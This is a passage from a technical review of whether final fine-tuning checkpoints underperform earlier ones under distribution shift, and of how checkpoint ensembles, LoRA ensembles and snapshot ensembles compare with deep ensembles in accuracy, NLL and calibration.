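Resistance to adversarial examples, which are images altered on purpose to fool the model, fell sharply late in training. On Caltech256, a set of photographs in 256 classes, it peaked at about 25% after some 400 updates and dropped to about 10% by convergence. The loss was small for the natural shifts in DomainNet, so whether late training "harms robustness" depends largely on the kind of robustness.

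### A language model that trained for ten epochs

Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest evidence of a final checkpoint doing worse than an earlier one on shifted data, in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*. They fine-tuned the open language model LLaMA-3.1-8B on 100,000 maths problems with worked solutions. The problems derive from the training sets of the GSM8K and MATH benchmarks, so the test sets of both count as source data. The table compares accuracy (%) after three epochs and after ten.

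| Test set | Epoch 3 | Epoch 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (source) | 75.6 | 76.4 |
| MATH (source) | 28.9 | 28.5 |
| SVAMP | 77.1 | 75.3 |
| ASDiv | 81.7 | 79.1 |
| MAWPS | 89.7 | 89.6 |
| TabMWP | 67.1 | 63.6 |
| Minerva | 27.4 | 29.2 |
| MMLU-STEM | 17.9 | 12.0 |
| Average of the six shifted sets | 60.2 | 58.1 |

Source accuracy hardly changed, while average accuracy on the shifted sets fell by 2.1 points. Nearly half of that fall comes from MMLU-STEM, a four-option multiple-choice science test. Both scores on that test are below the 25% expected from guessing, so incorrectly formatted answers may be part of the problem. Without MMLU-STEM, the average falls by 1.2 points. Ruan and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and the comparison involves one run.

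Small changes to the prompt had a similar effect. The epoch-10 model was slightly ahead of the epoch-3 model on the unaltered GSM8K questions, but it averaged 72.4% to the epoch-3 model's 74.1% when the prompt included a short, harmless opening, such as a promise to work through the problem step by step.

Confidence changed more than accuracy did. ECE rose from 0.145 to 0.204, and most of the later model's answers had confidence above 0.9. Perplexity on GSM8K was about four and a half times as high at epoch 10. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the NLL per token, so it rises when the model gives less probability to the reference solution. A maths problem usually has several valid solutions, but the training data often contain only one of them. Every update raises the probability of the next token in that solution and lowers the probability of all the alternatives. The model can keep reaching the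 right answer through its most probable solution while giving less and less probability to other correct solutions.

Ruan and colleagues call this "over-memorization". They saw the same pattern of rising perplexity and steady accuracy in other model families, in code generation and science questions, and with training sets of 5,000, 30,000 and 100,000 problems. A lower learning rate delayed the rise in perplexity. At a tenth of the usual rate, perplexity was still fairly low after ten epochs but had climbed to 16 after twenty.

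They also looked for the checkpoint that did best on the shifted tests. With LoRA, this was epoch 1, which averaged 71.32%, against 67.88% for the epoch-9 checkpoint they would have picked by validation accuracy. With PiSSA, a variant of LoRA, epoch 1 scored 68.04% and the final epoch 65.52%. These averages aren't comparable with those in the table, but the gaps of 3.4 and 2.5 points look like a good argument for stopping early.

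However, they identified the epoch-1 checkpoints from the shifted test scores, so someone without target labels would need another rule. The checkpoint with the lowest validation perplexity was from epoch 2 both times. With LoRA it scored 70.56%, which keeps most of the gain, but with PiSSA it scored 65.46%, no better than the final checkpoint. Choosing it also lowered source accuracy by between one and three points.

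### Seeing a better checkpoint and choosing one

In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) studied how much of the apparent gain from an earlier checkpoint is real. They used 1,038 checkpoints from 75 fine-tuning runs of open language models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Each run trained a model to answer maths or commonsense questions on fewer than 3,000 examples, for what works out at about three epochs in most runs and nine in a few. The median gap in test accuracy between a run's best and worst checkpoints was 3.5 percentage points.

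They then tried to exploit it with three rules for choosing a checkpoint. The first two require the model to generate answers to held-out validation questions. The first picks the checkpoint with the most correct answers. The second, which needs no labels, finds the most common answer to each question across all checkpoints and picks the checkpoint that matches these answers most often. The third picks the checkpoint with the lowest NLL on the reference answers. The table shows each rule's gain over the final checkpoint on separate test questions, in percentage points with 95% intervals. The commonsense results come from 12 new runs, for which Chang and colleagues fixed the whole procedure before training.

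| Selection rule | Maths, 60 runs | Commonsense, 12 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Validation accuracy | +0.01 (−0.33 to +0.35) | +0.09 (−0.06 to +0.22) |
| Agreement among checkpoints | +0.15 (−0.08 to +0.37) | +0.12 (−0.03 to +0.28) |
| Validation NLL | −0.70 (−1.37 to −0.09) | −0.96 (−1.38 to −0.26) |

Neither rule based on generated answers clearly beat keeping the last checkpoint, and choosing by NLL did worse. This fits Ruan and colleagues' runs, where NLL was lowest at early checkpoints, before source accuracy peaked. Stopping training when validation loss starts to rise may give better probabilities but lower accuracy.

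Choosing a checkpoint by validation accuracy beat using the final one in 9 of the 19 maths configurations and did worse in 10. The rule worked better with more validation data, averaging 0.31 points below the final checkpoint with 32 questions and drawing level with about 300. In a further test on GSM8K with 1,024 questions, the gain was 0.35 points, but the interval ran from −0.36 to +1.34. Any advantage from choosing was too small for these experiments to establish, though this doesn't prove that the final checkpoint is as good as any other.

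Some of the 3.5-point difference is real, since early checkpoints have had little training, but part of the rest is luck. If ten checkpoints each had a true accuracy of 70% and were tested on 660 questions, chance alone would give each score a standard error of 1.8 points. If their errors were also independent, the top score would overstate that checkpoint's accuracy by an average of 2.7 points. Real checkpoints share most of their mistakes, which reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it.

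Chang and colleagues measured how much a checkpoint's advantage is inflated when it is chosen and scored on the same questions, which they call same-item optimism. They split the test questions in half and picked the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on one half. It beat the final checkpoint by 1.33 points on that half and by 0.05 points on the other, where the interval ran from −0.22 to +0.34.

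The same caution applies to the epoch-1 checkpoints above, although the gaps there were larger and one of them mostly remained when the checkpoint was chosen without the target data. It also applies to ASPEST. If ten checkpoints were equally good, the final one would rank first only one time in ten, so its failure to rank first in two runs is weak evidence that late training did harm. Comparing the final checkpoint with the average of all of them is sounder, because it doesn't involve selecting the best checkpoint.

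This study provides little evidence about shifted data because none of its test sets is deliberately shifted. The maths training problems derive from the same two benchmarks as the test questions, and the commonsense models were trained and tested on the same family of tasks. Real shift could widen the differences between checkpoints, but it would also make source validation data a worse guide to those differences.

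Chang and colleagues also select a single checkpoint every time and don't test ensembles. Their agreement rule uses the most common answer among the checkpoints, which is what an ensemble would give by majority vote, but only to rank the individual checkpoints.

### Problems that earlier checkpoints solved

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* that checkpoints from the same run often get different questions right. They trained three versions of the Qwen2.5 language model on 4,000 maths problems, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a checker accepts. They saved eight checkpoints per run and had each one answer every benchmark question once, choosing the most likely token at each step.

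After reinforcement learning, the final checkpoint of the 7-billion-parameter model solved 39.7% of OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, but 58.7% had a correct answer from at least one of the eight checkpoints. The difference, 19.0% of the benchmark, is the "temporal forgetting score". Across models and three benchmarks it ranged from 6.4% to 56.1%. (The abstract describes these figures as shares of the final model's errors, but by the definition they are shares of all questions.)

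The top of that range is misleading. It comes from GPQA, a science test with four options per question, on which the final checkpoint scored 25.3%, about what guessing would give. A model that guessed independently at each of eight checkpoints would get $1 - 0.75^8$, or 90%, of the questions right at least once, which would give it a forgetting score of 65% even though it never knew any of the answers.

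The issue is subtler on the other benchmarks. The score compares one checkpoint with the combined successes of all eight, so any single checkpoint would appear to have lost some correct answers. A mid-run checkpoint with the same accuracy as the final one would get the same score. The results are good evidence that checkpoints solve different problems, but not that the last is worse than the others.

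Comparing a fine-tuned model only with its starting point is simpler and avoids this. OpenR1-7B, a published reasoning model, scored 56.6% on OlympiadBench, up from its base model's 42.5%, but on 9.2% of the questions it was wrong where the base model had been right. Li and colleagues checked 13 published models and found that this loss, averaged over three benchmarks, ranged from 6.1% to 16.0% of questions.

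Their remedy is temporal sampling. Many systems already draw several answers to a hard question and then choose among them. Instead of drawing all $k$ from the final checkpoint, temporal sampling takes them in rotation from the last $t$ checkpoints. If checkpoint $j$ solves a given problem with probability $r_j$ and supplies $k_j$ of the answers, the chance that at least one is correct is

$$1 - \prod_{j=1}^{t} (1 - r_j)^{k_j}.$$

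Suppose one checkpoint solves problem A a tenth of the time and never solves problem B, while another does the reverse. Sampling 64 answers per problem from either checkpoint will almost certainly solve one problem but never the other, for an average of about 50%. Sampling 32 answers per problem from each checkpoint gives about a 97% chance of solving each problem.

For the 7-billion-parameter model after reinforcement learning, the gains over the final checkpoint were as follows, in percentage points rounded down. Both methods drew 64 answers per question.

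| How the answers are used | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one is correct | 19 | 13 | 4 |
| Majority vote | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| A reward model picks one | 7 | 8 | 1 |

The top row is an upper limit because it assumes someone can recognise the correct answer. The majority vote is the closest here to a checkpoint ensemble, and it improved on all three competitions. It uses the same total number of sampled answers, which removes one of the usual objections to ensembles. It does require storing and loading eight models, but Li and colleagues also got gains with small LoRA checkpoints.

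These tests are small, though. An AIME competition year has 30 problems, so eight points is between two and three problems. The answers were also sampled at a fairly conservative temperature of 0.6, and a higher temperature might have given the final checkpoint some of the same variety. As in the selection study, the models were trained and tested on competition maths, so the results aren't evidence about shift.

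Later work confirms that models lose solutions during training, and goes some way towards explaining it. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, sampled several answers per problem at each checkpoint, which gives an estimated probability of success instead of a single right or wrong. They then split the overall improvement into two parts:

$$\text{net gain} = \text{attained gain} - \text{unrecovered loss}.$$

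Attained gain is the average rise from a problem's starting probability to its highest so far, and unrecovered loss is the average fall from that highest probability to the current probability.

In reinforcement learning, a problem that the model always solves or never solves provides no training signal, so the problems it learns from keep changing. To isolate the effect of the order in which the model learns from problems, Shen and colleagues collected successful solutions from reinforcement learning runs and used supervised learning to train fresh copies of the starting models on them. Some copies saw the solutions in their original order and others in a random order. For a 3-billion-parameter model on maths, the net gain was 15.6 − 7.9 = 7.7 points with the original order and 14.0 − 3.6 = 10.4 points with the random order. Unrecovered loss was higher with the original order in all six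 combinations of model and task. It ranged from 4.7 to 12.4 points with the original order and from 2.8 to 7.2 points with the random order.

Noise inflates these losses somewhat, because each "best so far" is the highest of several estimates. But noise affects both orders, so it can't easily explain the difference between them. Mixing earlier successes back into the ordered training reduced the unrecovered loss in all six cases, although it improved final accuracy in only three. If training methods like this become standard, temporal sampling should have less to recover.

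### When the final checkpoint is likely to lag

Training for many epochs is the best-supported cause of a worse last checkpoint. Ruan and colleagues compared epochs 3 and 10 of the same run and found lower accuracy at epoch 10 on most of the shifted tests. The DomainNet curves also dipped after convergence. Ruan and colleagues recommend training for one to four epochs and consider the last checkpoint of such a run safe to use. Higher learning rates make perplexity rise earlier, so the number of epochs alone isn't a reliable guide.

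None of these studies tested whether the final checkpoint falls further behind on shifted data when there are fewer labels, though it ought to, because a small dataset is easier to memorise. ASPEST's diagnostic used 100 labels throughout. The runs that Chang and colleagues studied had fewer than 3,000 examples and showed no clear lag on unshifted tests. Ruan and colleagues' main comparison did show a lag with 100,000 examples, so a small dataset is evidently not required.

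The evidence on large shifts is mixed. Ruan and colleagues think the damage grows with the distance between training and test data, but they don't measure that distance, and their results on six shifted sets range from a loss of 5.9 points to a gain of 1.8. In Andreassen and colleagues' experiments, effective robustness disappeared on ImageNetV2, the set most like ImageNet, but partly remained on the two sets that look least like it.

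The effect of learning-rate decay on the lag is untested. Most fine-tuning recipes shrink the updates towards the end of a run. Without this decay, the weights are still moving at the end, so the final checkpoint depends partly on when training stops. Andreassen and colleagues tried different schedules and saw no significant change in effective robustness, but they were not looking at raw target accuracy. The main language-model runs of Ruan and colleagues, Li and colleagues and Chang and colleagues all used decay. Ruan and colleagues' model still lost accuracy on shifted data, so decay does not always prevent a lag, but a run without it might do worse.

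## Why would averaging checkpoints help, and what limits the gain?

The best checkpoint for shifted data is hard to identify, and averaging the predictions of several checkpoints removes the need to pick one. Because the logarithm is concave, the ensemble's NLL is never higher than the mean NLL of its members, but it can be higher than the final checkpoint's. Whether the ensemble beats the final checkpoint depends on how good the other members are and how much they disagree with it, and checkpoints from one run tend to disagree little.

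### Two inequalities

Let $p_k$ be the probability that checkpoint $k$ gives to the correct label of some input. The function $-\ln p$ is convex, meaning that its graph curves upward, so its value at an average is never above the average of its values:

$$-\ln\Bigl(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\Bigr) \;\le\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \bigl(-\ln p_k\bigr).$$

The left side is the ensemble's loss on this input, and the right side is the members' average loss. The same inequality holds after averaging over a test set, and the difference between the two sides is the spread. The spread is zero only if the members give the correct label the same probability on every input. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) note in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* that the inequality also holds for the Brier score, where the difference is the variance of the members' probabilities, summed over the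 labels.

Accuracy has no such guarantee. If three checkpoints assign the correct label in a two-label task probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.10, two of them are right, but the average is 0.40, so the ensemble is wrong. If the probabilities are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.90, only one checkpoint is right, but the average is 0.60, so the ensemble is right.

The second inequality concerns confidence:

$$\max_y \bar p(y) \;\le\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max_y p_k(y).$$

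An ensemble that averages its members' probabilities can't be more confident than its members are on average, because each member gives the ensemble's top label at most that member's own top probability. The ensemble's confidence equals the members' average if they all rank the same label first, and is lower otherwise. Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, use this limit to show that well-calibrated members need not make a well-calibrated ensemble. Suppose each member is right 80% of the time with an average confidence of 0.80, and the ensemble is right 83% of the time. The ensemble's average confidence can't exceed 0.80, so it is underconfident by at least three percentage points.

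This happened in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), which applied deep ensembles to forecasts of El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific. The ensembles had a worse ECE than almost all of their members, although they were still well calibrated. *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* (2020) likewise found that averaging usually harms calibration when the members are already calibrated or underconfident. Fine-tuned models are more often overconfident, in which case averaging at least moves confidence in the right direction.

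### When the average beats the final checkpoint

Both inequalities compare the ensemble with the average of its members. The ensemble can do better or worse than the final checkpoint, as two small examples show. Each example has two inputs, two possible classes and two checkpoints. The table gives the probability of the true class.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Case A:** early checkpoint | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
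| Late checkpoint | 0.90 | 0.05 | 1.55 |
| Average of the two | 0.75 | 0.325 | 0.71 |
| **Case B:** early checkpoint | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| Late checkpoint | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Average of the two | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.47 |

In case A, the late checkpoint gets the second input wrong with 0.95 confidence. The ensemble also gets it wrong, but its confidence in the wrong class is only 0.675. Averaging cuts the late checkpoint's NLL by more than half, though the early checkpoint alone has an even lower NLL. Accuracy alone would show no improvement over the late checkpoint.

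In case B, the early checkpoint is simply worse than the late one. The inequality still holds, since the averaged prediction's NLL of 0.47 is below the members' average of 0.54, but the late checkpoint alone has an NLL of 0.16. The late checkpoint got both answers right, and averaging only lowered the confidence in them.

The general condition follows from the definition of spread. If $\bar L$ is the members' average loss and $L_{\text{final}}$ the final checkpoint's, the ensemble has a lower loss than the final checkpoint exactly when

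$$\text{spread} > \bar L - L_{\text{final}}.$$

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, use the same condition to compare an ensemble with one larger model. In case A, the right side is negative (1.03 − 1.55), so any spread is enough. In case B, the spread would have to exceed 0.38, but it is only 0.07. The ensemble always beats a final checkpoint that is worse than the average member, so averaging looks very effective when the final checkpoint is badly overfitted.

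There is also a limit to how much averaging can increase NLL. If the final checkpoint is one of the $K$ members, the ensemble gives the correct label at least $1/K$ of the probability that the final checkpoint gave it. The ensemble's NLL can therefore be at most $\ln K$ higher, which is 0.69 for two members and 1.61 for five. The possible improvement is unbounded because the final checkpoint's NLL is unbounded. Averaging therefore reduces NLL most where the final checkpoint is confidently wrong and another member isn't.

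### Why checkpoints from one run make the same mistakes

How much the members can correct one another depends on how far their errors are correlated. Suppose the members' errors average zero and have the same variance $\sigma^2$, and any two have correlation $r$. The average of $K$ members then has an error variance of

$$\sigma^2\Bigl(r + \frac{1-r}{K}\Bigr).$$

Averaging more checkpoints reduces only the part of the variance that the checkpoints don't share, so the gain is smaller when they are highly correlated. With a correlation of 0.9, averaging five checkpoints reduces the variance by 8%, and no number of checkpoints can reduce it by more than 10%. With a correlation of 0.5, averaging two reduces it by 25%.

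Checkpoints from one run are likely to be highly correlated, because they learn from the same examples, including any with wrong labels, and each one starts with what the previous one learned. The best-known evidence comes from *Deep Ensembles*, in which Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) trained small image classifiers on CIFAR-10 from random weights. They compared the models in function space, meaning by their predictions on a set of images. The checkpoints from each run formed a cluster, separate from those of other runs. Models within a cluster could have quite different weights and still predict much the same labels.

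Loss basins help explain this. Once training has settled into a basin, many changes to the weights keep the loss low and leave most predictions unchanged. Runs from different random starts end up in different basins, and the resulting networks misclassify different images even when their accuracy is similar.

Fort and colleagues also tested the CIFAR-10 networks on images of house numbers, which belong to none of CIFAR-10's ten classes. They measured disagreement by Jensen-Shannon divergence, which reflects how far the members' predicted probabilities lie from their average. The divergence was 0.384 for models from independent runs and 0.153 for models from a single run, about two-fifths as much.

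These results are from 2019 and involve small networks trained from scratch, so they exaggerate how much less diverse a checkpoint ensemble is than a deep ensemble in fine-tuning. The members of a local deep ensemble usually share a basin, so they are more alike than the independent runs of Fort and colleagues.

A recent study of weight averaging in language models draws a similar line between errors that a single run can average away and errors that it can't. *Trajectory Soup* treats the loss near its minimum as a bowl and derives the expected excess loss of $K$ averaged checkpoints from one run:

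$$\text{excess loss} = B + \frac{V_{\text{within}}}{K_{\text{eff}}} + V_{\text{between}}.$$

$B$ is a bias that depends on which checkpoints go into the average. $V_{\text{within}}$ comes from fluctuations along the run, and $K_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective number of checkpoints, which is below $K$ when their fluctuations are positively correlated. $V_{\text{between}}$ comes from differences between this run and other possible runs. Adding checkpoints from the same run doesn't change $V_{\text{between}}$, but averaging over $N$ independent runs divides it by $N$.

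In an accompanying experiment, merging six checkpoints from each of two runs produced a better model than merging twelve from either run alone. The single runs saved checkpoints twice as often, so each merge had the same number to choose from. However, the two runs together used twice as much training, so the result shows that a second run helps but not that it is the best use of a fixed training budget. The experiment also averaged weights, and the formula may not carry over exactly to averaged predictions.

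### How shared training reduces the spread

In November 2026, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues reported how quickly the benefit shrinks as models share more of their training. They used small language models that read text one byte at a time. They trained a parent model, copied it at several points, and trained each copy to the end on the same remaining data as the parent, but in a different order. They then compared the spread of each parent and copy with that of two models that had different starting weights and data orders throughout.

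If two models share the first $b$ units of a run of length $T$, the share of the spread they lose is approximately

$$0.857\,\Bigl(\frac{b}{T}\Bigr)^{0.445}.$$

The table compares this formula, which Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted on recent web text, with their measurements on held-out text from the training source. The ranges cover six model sizes.

| Share of training in common | Spread kept, by the formula | Spread kept, measured |
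|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 92% | 90–104% |
| 2.5% | 83% | 83–97% |
| 12.5% | 66% | 66–72% |
| 50% | 37% | not measured |
| 62.5% | 30% | 25–38% |
| 90% | 18% | not measured |

Branching halfway through therefore loses about 63% of the spread, and branching with a tenth of the run left loses about 82%. The second figure is an extrapolation and probably too low, because the formula would still leave 14% of the spread between two models that share all of their training, when such models are identical and have none.

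The first row suggests that the starting weights matter less than how long the models train separately. Those pairs started from the same weights and differed only in the order of their data, yet they had nearly as much spread as independent runs. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) found something similar with ensembles of language models, where changing only the data order or only the starting weights gave most of the benefit of changing both. Fort and colleagues had found that starting weights were the stronger source of disagreement in their image classifiers, so the effect of starting weights may vary with the kind of model.

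The improvements are small. For models with 2.8 million parameters, the independent pair and the pair that branched after 62.5% of training had the same average loss, 1.542 bits per byte. Averaging the probabilities reduced it by 0.028 (1.8%) for the independent pair and 0.007 (0.5%) for the branched pair.

The formula is only a rough guide to checkpoint ensembles. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used models with at most 170 million parameters, with one parent and one independent reference at each size. They pre-trained the models on text but did not fine-tune them. They measured log loss, so the percentages don't apply directly to accuracy or abstention. In these fits they computed the spread for averaged logits, although averaging probabilities gave similar trends with model size elsewhere in the study.

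The biggest difference is that their branches split from a shared point and train separately, while a checkpoint ensemble uses successive checkpoints from one run. Both branches in a pair train to the end, so they are about equally good. The earlier members of a checkpoint ensemble have had less training, so some of their disagreement with the final checkpoint comes from being worse. Both branches also move away from the point where they split, whereas only one stretch of training separates two successive checkpoints. If the random part of training resembles a random walk, the difference between two branches that each train for 1,000 steps after the split has twice the variance of the difference between two checkpoints 1,000 steps apart.

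For fine-tuning, it's unclear what should count as shared training. If pre-training counts, two separate fine-tuning runs share almost all their history, and the formula would predict little spread for a local deep ensemble too. That fits Sadrtdinov and colleagues' finding that local ensembles disagree less than global ones. But fine-tuning usually brings new data and a new task, and Ravanbakhsh and colleagues never changed the data source at the branching point.

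### Ensembles of LoRA adapters

LoRA lets an ensemble store many members in little space, but it also restricts how far they can differ. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues froze their parent models after 62.5% of training and trained two adapters on each. These pairs kept only 9–18% of the spread of independent runs, which was a quarter to a half of the spread kept by pairs with fully trainable weights from the same starting point. The average of two adapters also had a higher loss than a single full continuation. However, the adapters used a different learning rate and a fresh optimizer, so the restriction to small matrices may not be the only cause.

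A higher rank, which makes the added matrices larger, improved the individual adapters at every model size, but its effect on spread was mixed. In the largest model, the share of spread kept rose from 10% to 18% between the lowest and highest ranks, but in the smallest it fell from 11% to 9%. *POETS* (2026), which trains several language-model policies on one shared backbone, found a more consistent benefit, with disagreement increasing as adapter rank rose from 16 to 256. Giving each member its own random weighting of the training examples increased disagreement further. This is easy to do with parallel adapters, but successive checkpoints of one run share their earlier training data.

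Ensembling can help even when the members differ only slightly. Ying, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding*, trained 261 LoRA models on one backbone to predict brain activity in people watching television and films. On films unlike the training material, the best single model's predictions had a correlation of 0.228 with the recorded activity, compared with 0.247 for an ensemble of 15 selected models and 0.248 for all 261. On new episodes of the series used for training, the correlations were 0.327, 0.341 and 0.343. In both cases, the 15-model ensemble achieved most of the gain, and adding the remaining models helped little. Because the adapters were trained separately, these results are evidence about models that share a backbone, not about checkpoints from the same run.

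### Disagreement on shifted data

One might expect averaging to help more under distribution shift, because members tend to disagree more on unfamiliar inputs. Fort and colleagues saw this with blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Independent runs disagreed more than models sampled around a single run, and the gap was wider on the corrupted images. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found a larger spread between separately trained models on specialised text, such as chess games, chemical formulas and computer-checkable proofs, than on ordinary web text.

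Abe and colleagues examined why ensemble members disagree more on shifted data. They compared familiar and shifted images on which the individual members were, on average, equally uncertain, and found that the members disagreed almost equally on both. Shifted data produce more disagreement mainly because they contain more inputs on which each model is individually unsure. The ensembles in this study consisted of independent training runs, whose disagreement should be better at detecting unfamiliar inputs than disagreement among checkpoints.

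Averaging doesn't correct the most dangerous errors, those that every checkpoint makes with high confidence. If every checkpoint gives a wrong label a probability of 0.99, so does the average. An early checkpoint can help only if it was saved before the model started giving the wrong label such a high probability.

### Which checkpoints to include

For two checkpoints, the arithmetic gives a fairly exact idea of how weak an early member can be. Let $\rho$ be the early checkpoint's probability for the correct label divided by the late checkpoint's. Replacing the late checkpoint with the average of the two lowers the loss on that input by

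$$\ln\frac{1+\rho}{2}.$$

If an early checkpoint gives the correct label twice the probability that the late one does, averaging their probabilities equally lowers the NLL by 0.41 relative to the late checkpoint alone. If it gives half the probability, averaging raises the NLL by 0.29. An early checkpoint that doubles the probability on half of the inputs and halves it on the rest has the same NLL as the late one, and averaging the two lowers the NLL by 0.06. Averaging stops helping when the early checkpoint halves the probability on 58% of the inputs and doubles it on the rest, which makes its own NLL 0.12 higher than the late checkpoint's.

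This margin shrinks quickly as the checkpoints become more alike. If their probabilities differ by a factor of only $\rho = 1.1$, the spread is 0.001, and averaging helps only if the early checkpoint's NLL is no more than about 0.002 above the final checkpoint's. For small differences, the spread is about $(\ln \rho)^2/8$, so halving $\ln \rho$ cuts the spread to a quarter.

The spacing between checkpoints matters more than how many there are. Five checkpoints from the last few hundred steps need five forward passes but may give nearly identical predictions. Checkpoints further apart have had more time to diverge, but some of them will have had less training.

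The learning rate affects how far apart the checkpoints need to be. Fort and colleagues found that changing the order of the data produced more disagreement at higher learning rates, where each update is noisier. The learning rate usually decays during training, which brings the last checkpoints closer together. If it falls linearly from its peak to zero, the last tenth of the steps accounts for only 1% of the run's summed learning rate, and the last half for 25%. Spacing checkpoints evenly by summed learning rate, rather than by step, is a reasonable alternative. Cyclic schedules, which raise the rate again after each saved checkpoint, can also keep them apart.

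Using earlier checkpoints to get more disagreement eventually stops helping. An experiment by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues illustrates the problem, although it used late branches. They rewarded a branch for disagreeing with its parent, which raised the spread for averaged logits to between 2.3 and 2.7 times its previous level. The members' average loss rose by almost as much as the spread, and when they averaged probabilities instead of logits, the ensemble got worse at all four model sizes. At one size they also tried weaker rewards, which lowered the ensemble's loss slightly. An early checkpoint poses the same trade-off, because a poorly trained model disagrees with a good one on many inputs simply by being wrong.

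*Trajectory Soup* found that weight averaging performed best with roughly 10 to 16 checkpoints in total. Adding lower-ranked checkpoints beyond that brought no steady gain and often reduced performance. When it included enough weak checkpoints, a merge from four runs did worse than the best merge from two.

However, a model that performs worse alone can be a better ensemble member. Kim and colleagues found that members of a large ensemble should train for more epochs, and with less regularisation, than a model meant to be used alone. Each member then overfits more, but separate runs overfit in different ways, so their errors partly cancel. Late checkpoints from a single run have probably overfitted to the same examples in much the same way, so averaging them is unlikely to give the same benefit. A checkpoint from before the overfitting is a better candidate for the average.

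Checking whether a checkpoint belongs in the ensemble requires measuring both its disagreement with the others and its loss. Disagreement is easy to measure on unlabelled target data because it depends only on the predictions, but measuring the loss requires target labels.

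## Are checkpoint ensembles as accurate as deep ensembles?

An ensemble of fully trained, independent networks is usually more accurate than an ensemble of the same number of checkpoints from one run. The gap is narrower in fine-tuning, where separate runs usually produce fairly similar networks. Sadrtdinov and colleagues ran the closest test. Checkpoints taken along one extended run were about as accurate as a local deep ensemble, and a branching variant called StarSSE was more accurate than the local ensemble in five of six comparisons. Both methods were less accurate than a global deep ensemble in all six. They also needed more training than ordinary checkpoints do, and both did worse than the local ensemble on corrupted images.

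### Checkpoints from an ordinary run

The early comparisons used small networks trained from random weights and tested on data like the training data. In 2017, Chen, Lundberg and Lee saved a checkpoint after every epoch and stopped training once the validation score had gone ten epochs without improving. They then averaged the predictions of the $k$ checkpoints with the best validation scores, where

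$$k = \min(a+5,\; b,\; n).$$

Here $a$ is the number of epochs without improvement after which training stops (ten), $b$ is the epoch with the best score, and $n$ is the total number of epochs. If the best score comes at epoch 50, the ensemble has 15 members. If it comes at epoch 3, the ensemble has only three, so it excludes most of the checkpoints saved after the peak.

Their deep ensemble combined the best checkpoint from each of five runs with different starting weights. The table gives 95% intervals for the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, over the single checkpoint with the best validation score.

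| Dataset | Checkpoint ensemble, one run | Deep ensemble, five runs |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.9 to 2.3 | 3.7 to 4.8 |
| Reuters news stories, 46 topics | 1.1 to 1.4 | 1.5 to 2.6 |

Going by the midpoints, an ensemble of checkpoints from one run achieved about half of the deep ensemble's gain on CIFAR-10 and 60% of it on Reuters. Each figure is an average over dozens of learning rates, some far from the best, so a well-tuned network could gain a different amount.

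With each method at its best learning rate on CIFAR-10, the checkpoint ensemble reached its peak after about 50 epochs of training, compared with about 280 in total for the deep ensemble's five separate runs. But at inference, the checkpoint ensemble at its peak required 15 forward passes per image, three times as many as the deep ensemble, for about half the gain.

Chen, Lundberg and Lee also predicted drops in patients' blood oxygen during surgery. At the best learning rate, the checkpoint ensemble raised the area under the precision-recall curve, a score suited to rare events, from 0.233 to 0.236. This is a weaker test than the other two because they had used their surgical data to choose the formula for $k$. It also included no deep ensemble for comparison.

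The method is still in use. *One Model for All* (2025), a paper on recognising emotions from recordings of the brain's electrical activity, averages the five fine-tuning checkpoints with the highest validation accuracy.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Snapshot Ensembles*, gained less from ordinary checkpoints. They averaged the predictions of five or six checkpoints taken at equal intervals through a standard run on CIFAR-100. This lowered the error of two residual networks by about a point and slightly raised the error of two DenseNets, another type of image classifier. Their standard schedule cut the learning rate halfway and three-quarters of the way through training. In the DenseNets they examined, the checkpoints from before the first cut, about half of the ensemble, were much less accurate than the later ones. The later checkpoints were in the same minimum as the final one and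 made very similar predictions, so combining them added little.

Selecting by validation score would have excluded the weak half. This may be why Chen, Lundberg and Lee had better results, but the two studies also used different networks.

### Restarting the learning rate

Huang and colleagues' solution was to change the training schedule so that every saved checkpoint is both accurate and different from the others. They divide a run of $T$ updates into $M$ cycles and set the learning rate at update $t$ to

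$$\alpha(t) = \frac{\alpha_0}{2}\left(\cos\left(\frac{\pi\,\mathrm{mod}(t-1,\lceil T/M\rceil)}{\lceil T/M\rceil}\right)+1\right),$$

where $\alpha_0$ is the rate at the start of each cycle. With 300 epochs, six cycles and $\alpha_0 = 0.2$, the rate starts at 0.2, passes 0.1 after 25 epochs and is close to zero after 50. The training program saves a checkpoint there and puts the rate back up to 0.2.

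The low learning rate at the end of a cycle lets the network settle into a minimum. The rate then jumps, which makes the updates large enough to move the network out, and it usually settles into a different minimum. The network keeps much of what it has learned, so it recovers with less training than a new network would need to reach the same accuracy. In Huang and colleagues' tests, most of the saved checkpoints were in a different minimum from the final one, and they were about equally accurate.

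For a fair comparison with independent networks, Huang and colleagues also ran the same cycles but started each one from new random weights. The resulting deep ensemble has the same total training and number of members as the snapshot ensemble, but each network gets only a fifth or a sixth of the usual training. The table shows CIFAR-100 error rates in percent, with $\alpha_0 = 0.2$ for the snapshot ensembles.

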